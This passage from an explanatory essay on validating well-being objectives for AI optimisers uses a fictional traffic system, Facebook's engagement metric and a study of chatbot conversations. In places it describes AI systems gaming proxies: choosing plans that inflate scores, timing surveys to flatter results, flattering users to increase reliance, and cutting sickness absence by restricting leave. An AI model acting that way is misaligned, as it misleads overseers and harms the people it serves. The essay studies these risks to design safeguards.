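| Validation measure | Traffic improved as scored | Still no gain | Gain | No gain |
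| Comparison | Traffic improved as scored | Gain appears | Unclear | Unclear |
| Time allowed | Traffic improved as scored | Still no gain | Usually a gain | Gain appears |

The observers should go first because they need only a week. They time journeys and measure noise at randomly selected junctions, including some without sensors, and compare their figures with those used to calculate the system's score. If the figures disagree, the engineer has to repair the software, and the council still doesn't know whether the weights are right. Trying other comparison cities is also quick if a national survey already covers them. If Harnwick improved relative to five similar cities but not relative to Aldmere, Aldmere was a poor comparison.

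Diaries help to show whether the objective or the measure is at fault. If residents are calmer on the road and sleep as well as before, the lights have probably helped them in a way that the life-satisfaction question didn't capture. The last check shows whether a benefit is slow to appear or is one that the survey will never detect, but it requires the council to leave the weights unchanged for a year.

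The table assumes a single fault. If there are two, the council will have to repair the one it finds and run the comparison again. The table also lets the council identify the objective as the fault only by ruling out everything else, which is a weak basis for changing it. A more direct test is to run the same software with different weights, as with the two versions of the journey planner, and see whether residents do better.

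### Why a match is weak support for the weights

Suppose instead that the system makes traffic faster and crossings safer, and life satisfaction rises by 0.02 points. On scales from 0 to 1, speed has improved by 0.12 and safety by 0.04. If the objective weights the two equally, its score has risen by 0.08, and the council may announce that the residents' weights have passed the test. Other weights would have passed it too:

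| Weight on speed | Weight on safety | Rise in the objective | Life satisfaction gained per point of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Multiplying the last two columns gives 0.02 in every row. Nobody knows beforehand how much life satisfaction a point of the objective corresponds to, so every row fits the result exactly. The rise in life satisfaction does count against an objective that would have scored the new lights below the old ones, such as one based almost entirely on quiet streets, if the streets became noisier. But it is a much better reason for the council to keep the system than to keep these weights.

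### The identification problem

Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if an unlimited amount of the same kind of data would leave only one possible value for it. Harnwick's weights are far from identified. In the U_Total formula, every resident has a separate weight for every cluster. With four aims and weights that add up to 1, each resident has three weights that can vary freely, so 300,000 adults have 900,000. The city's average life satisfaction adds one number a year. The council knows which weights residents stated, but it wants to learn from the well-being data whether those weights make residents' lives go best.

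More years of data would not be enough. If all residents have the same preference functions, the formula simplifies to

U_Total = N × Σᵢ w̄ᵢ fᵢ(Cᵢ)

where w̄ᵢ is the average weight on cluster i. A city in which everyone divides their points evenly between speed and safety has the same total as one in which half the residents care only about speed and half only about safety. No series of totals can distinguish these two cities.

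City-wide figures could therefore reveal at most the average weights, and might not reveal even those. Because the system applies one set of weights everywhere, speed and safety may improve in a fixed proportion. If speed always gains three points when safety gains one, the results will fit every row of the table above, however many years of data are collected.

The data can discriminate between weights only if speed and safety move separately. The council could arrange this by using different weights in different districts and deciding by lottery which district gets which. Suppose the changes, relative to what would have happened without the system, are:

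| District's objective | Improvement in speed | Improvement in safety | Rise in life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours speed | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Favours safety | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Let *a* be the rise in life satisfaction if speed went from 0 to 1, and *b* the rise if safety did. Then

0.20a + 0.05b = 0.07
0.05a + 0.20b = 0.13

Only a = 0.2 and b = 0.6 satisfy both equations. Safety matters three times as much as speed, so the weights that best fit life satisfaction are 0.75 for safety and 0.25 for speed. To do the same for all four of its aims, the council would need at least four different sets of weights.

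Real figures would be less clear. Evaluators would need to survey about 35,000 people in each district before the change and another 35,000 after it just to establish that 0.07 and 0.13 differ. Traffic also crosses district boundaries, so a queue that starts in one district can distort the result in the next. The result would still be an average, and to learn one resident's weights, the council would have to track her life satisfaction under several objectives, each for long enough to affect it, which could take a decade. Well-being data can realistically help the council choose between a few rival objectives, but the council will have to keep asking residents about their individual weights.

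### Goodhart's law

When the council revises the objective in response to the survey, the survey starts to influence what the system does. The economist Charles Goodhart warned in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. Goodhart's law is best known in the form "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote later.

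Part of the effect comes from selection alone. Write a timing plan's score as P = V + e, where V is the good it does and e is error, both measured from their averages. If the two are unrelated and follow bell curves, then

expected V = P × var(V) / (var(V) + var(e))

If plans' true value and the error in their scores vary equally, a plan that scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points better than average. A system that searches thousands of plans for the highest score will therefore tend to pick plans whose scores are too high.

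Such a plan still does some good. The damage is worse when the search finds plans unlike any the council had in mind, such as holding traffic in side streets that have no sensors. People can also change their behaviour in response to the score. If the lights give priority to buses, a bus company could send near-empty buses through busy junctions to keep its routes moving.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

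The best-documented case of a well-being aim turned into a proxy is Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed, the personalised list of posts users scroll through. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reconstructed it from internal documents for The Wall Street Journal in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, said the aim was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being. He cited research suggesting that passively consuming media was worse for people than interacting with others, and he expected users to spend less time on Facebook. Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, gave the same rationale publicly in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing*. According to the internal documents, the company also had a less publicised motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through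 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

Facebook used points to score how "meaningful" an interaction was. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or message earned 30. Multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. According to an internal note described by KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, staff based the weights on experiments in which some posts received a few more likes or comments. They used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write. So the weights reflected what kept people posting, which isn't the same as what made them feel better. Axios reported at the time that Facebook also stopped measuring success by time spent on the platform and switched to engagement, such as comments.

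By that standard the change worked. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close contacts more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many felt the quality of their feeds had declined. Company researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

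Publishers and politicians had also adapted to the formula. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. Hagey and Horwitz report that some European parties told Facebook they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

Facebook's angry-face reaction shows how much a single weight can matter. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* reports that Facebook had counted every emoji reaction as five likes since 2017. An employee warned that this could favour controversial posts, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. The company cut the angry reaction's weight to four in 2018 and eventually to zero. Nieman Lab (2021), a journalism site at Harvard, reports that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and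 graphic violence.

Other repairs were less effective. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its software classified as bad, but a few posts had scores as high as a billion and stayed near the top of the feed anyway. In spring 2020 the company stopped using the likelihood of long reshare chains to boost civic and health posts. Staff wanted to extend this change to other subjects. Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but according to a team leader's memo he added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI, or meaningful social interactions, was the company's proxy, so this condition ruled out any correction that materially reduced the proxy itself.

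Facebook disputed the newspaper's account. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the reporters that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to deal with this. A spokesman pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Replying for the company in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) said the series contained "deliberate mischaracterizations" and attributed false motives to Facebook's leaders and staff. He accepted that outsiders were entitled to hold the company to account.

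Nobody in this dispute produced a before-and-after measurement of users' life satisfaction or feelings. Columbia Journalism Review's summary of the newspaper's findings, that the change did nothing for users' well-being, goes further than the evidence. An angrier feed is a reason for concern, but some users may also have felt closer to their friends. Van der Maden and colleagues criticise the lack of any public assessment of the metric's effects on life satisfaction or social connection. The case is good evidence that a proxy can drift from its purpose, but it does not show how much users' well-being changed, or in which direction.

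### Ratings in the moment and later regret

A company could try to avoid these problems by asking users to rate each interaction, but users may approve of something they later regret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility using about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead a user to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare; Anthropic estimates roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

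The researchers then classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The table compares the share of thumbs up with the average for all rated interactions:

| What the conversation could distort | Moderate or severe potential for harm | Signs that the harm had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
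| Actions | Above average | Below average |

A typical case in the bottom row is someone who sends a partner a message that Claude drafted, then comes back to say "it wasn't me". This suggests approval followed by regret, though the researchers compared different conversations and didn't ask the same people for a second rating. They also often identified harm from the user's own words of regret, so low ratings in those cases are unsurprising. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how users would have rated a more cautious reply. People who rate conversations may not be typical users.

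People gave higher ratings to risky conversations, which is still a warning for anyone who trains a system on ratings. The top row is more worrying for a well-being check because users who had adopted false beliefs continued to approve. Asking them again later might not have revealed the harm, and only evidence from outside the conversation could have.

Training on ratings does not necessarily make the problem worse, however. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts what people will prefer and helps developers train a chatbot. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, and used the preference model to choose among them. Choosing from more replies barely changed the share of disempowering ones. This preference model favoured helpful, honest and harmless replies, so a model trained on raw thumbs-up data might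 have done worse.

### Predicting long-term well-being from short-term results

If a rating comes too early and life satisfaction too late, the council could look for early results that predict the late one. Medical researchers call such a result a *surrogate*. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when a surrogate can safely replace the outcome it stands for. Let Z be whether a person has the system, S the short-term result and L the long-term outcome. Besides requiring that S predicts L, his criterion requires that

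P(L | S, Z) = P(L | S)

In other words, if we know someone's short-term result (S), learning whether they had the system doesn't change our prediction of their long-term result (L). All of the system's effect on L has to come through S.

A single early result will rarely meet this condition. In 2019 the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several into a *surrogate index*. To use one for the journey planner, Harnwick would first take an existing panel from elsewhere and estimate how tension on journeys and hours of sleep predict life satisfaction three years later. Suppose each point less tension goes with 0.08 points more life satisfaction, and each extra hour of sleep with 0.2 points more. If the lottery shows that the planner lowers tension by 0.5 points and costs people six minutes of sleep, its predicted long-term effect is

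0.5 × 0.08 − 0.1 × 0.2 = +0.02

Athey and her co-authors tried their method on a job-training programme in California. They found that data on employment in the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect over nine years.

Besides a fair comparison, such as a lottery, the method needs two assumptions. Prentice's condition has to hold for the early results taken together, and their relationship with the long-term outcome has to be the same in the trial as in the older data. In the simple equation

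L = c + bS + dZ

d has to be zero and b has to keep its old value. An AI system can break either assumption. If the planner sends people home by quiet back roads, they may be calmer but no longer pass the shops where they used to meet friends. Their tension falls while their lives get lonelier, so d is negative. Or perhaps tension predicted dissatisfaction in the older data mainly because tense drivers had long commutes. A planner that plays soothing music would reduce the tension and leave the commute as long as before, so most of the predicted gain would never arrive.

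Doctors have made this mistake. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress them. When researchers ran a large trial in the late 1980s, more than twice as many patients died on two of these drugs as on a placebo.

An optimiser makes the problem harder because it searches for any way to raise S, and raising S alone is often easier than improving people's lives. A surrogate that worked under last year's objective may fail once the objective is revised. The council therefore has to keep following some residents for the full three years and compare the predictions with what happened.

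Ruan and colleagues propose adding well-being to the system's objective with the formula R = αΠ + βF, where Π is profit, engagement or output, F is flourishing, and α and β are weights. Because surveys are too slow for fast-moving uses of AI, they would add indicators that organisations can track in real time, such as workplace and healthcare records. They note that some of these are ambiguous, since more sickness absence may mean that people are less healthy or that they find it easier to take leave. A system rewarded for reducing absence could do so by making leave harder to get. Ruan and colleagues don't consider their framework ready to serve as an autonomous reward function.

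### When the system changes what people want

So far, residents' wishes have stayed fixed, but the system can change them. Suppose residents give short journeys an average of 30 points out of 100, the system speeds up the roads, and some bus passengers buy cars. At the next update, short journeys get 40 points, so the system favours cars more. After a few rounds, the objective may fit residents' wishes better than before, and their life satisfaction may have risen. Yet they might have been just as content if the city had improved its buses instead, and nobody chose between these two outcomes.

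Aliman and Kester hope that their conjecture that well-being reduces moral disagreement will become a "self-fulfilling prophecy", which would make it easier to write an objective most people accept. But if the system helped produce the agreement, the agreement is poor evidence that the objective was right to begin with.

There is already some evidence that AI systems can change what people want. Ruan and colleagues describe an experiment that assigned people to chatbots with different levels of flattery for three weeks. Those with the more flattering chatbots became less satisfied with their face-to-face interactions and were more likely to return to the chatbot. If the developers had asked them afterward whether they preferred the company of the chatbot or of other people, the answers would partly have reflected the chatbot's influence.

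If Harnwick still has a lottery, it can measure such an influence by asking people with the planner, and people still waiting for it, to divide their 100 points again. If the first group gives short journeys 38 points on average and the second gives them 30, the planner has probably caused the difference. The council can judge the planner by both sets of weights. If the planner does well on both, the change in wishes doesn't affect the verdict. If it does well only on the new weights, residents need to discuss whether they are glad to have changed. The council shouldn't count the change itself as a success.

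A system can also influence survey answers without changing anyone's life or wishes. The planner could ask people how they feel only after a smooth journey, or first remind them how many minutes it has saved them. A randomly timed survey that never mentions the planner avoids both problems, as long as someone other than the planner's operator runs it.

### Safeguards for the next revision

Fixing the validation measure in advance rules out cherry-picking but doesn't help with harms that nobody foresaw, such as lorries at four in the morning. The council should therefore be able to add measures after the launch but not drop any. If it has to replace a question, it should ask both the old and new versions in at least one survey.

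Withholding some indicators from the optimiser gives the council a check that the software can't optimise for directly. The staff who adjust the weights shouldn't see those results until they have chosen. Suppose they try ten sets of weights that are equally good, and estimate the effect of each with a standard error of 0.05 points. The best of the ten will look about 0.08 points better than the average through luck alone, and a new survey of different residents would reveal this. Once the council has used a withheld result to choose weights, it needs fresh data for the next choice. Residents also have a right to know how the council judges a system that runs their streets, so it should publish the questions and temporarily withhold only the answers.

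Independent data collection matters because an operator has reasons to keep bad results private. Facebook designed the formula, surveyed its own users and decided what to publish, so the public learned about the surveys three years later from internal documents. A statistical office could run Harnwick's survey and announce the publication date beforehand. It would still need the operator's records of which weights were in use, where and when, so the council should require access to them in the contract. Ruan and colleagues add that the organisation deploying a system shouldn't set the thresholds for acceptable harm on its own.

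Finally, before the launch, the council should write a rule for when to revise the objective. If life satisfaction takes two years to settle and residents update their weights every year, each survey will reflect a mixture of objectives. Harnwick could agree to change the weights at most once every three years, and only if the four checks suggest the objective is at fault and the new weights do better among residents whose answers weren't used to choose them. But if injuries or lost sleep in any district exceed an agreed limit, the council should restore the old timings immediately and look for the cause afterwards.

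The rule should also specify what happens when a repair lowers the system's score. At Facebook, a material loss on the proxy was enough to block a repair. Harnwick should go ahead with one if the independent evidence shows that residents are better off, because the score was only a proxy for their well-being. The exception is a loss of satisfaction that residents knowingly accept for something else, such as safer crossings.
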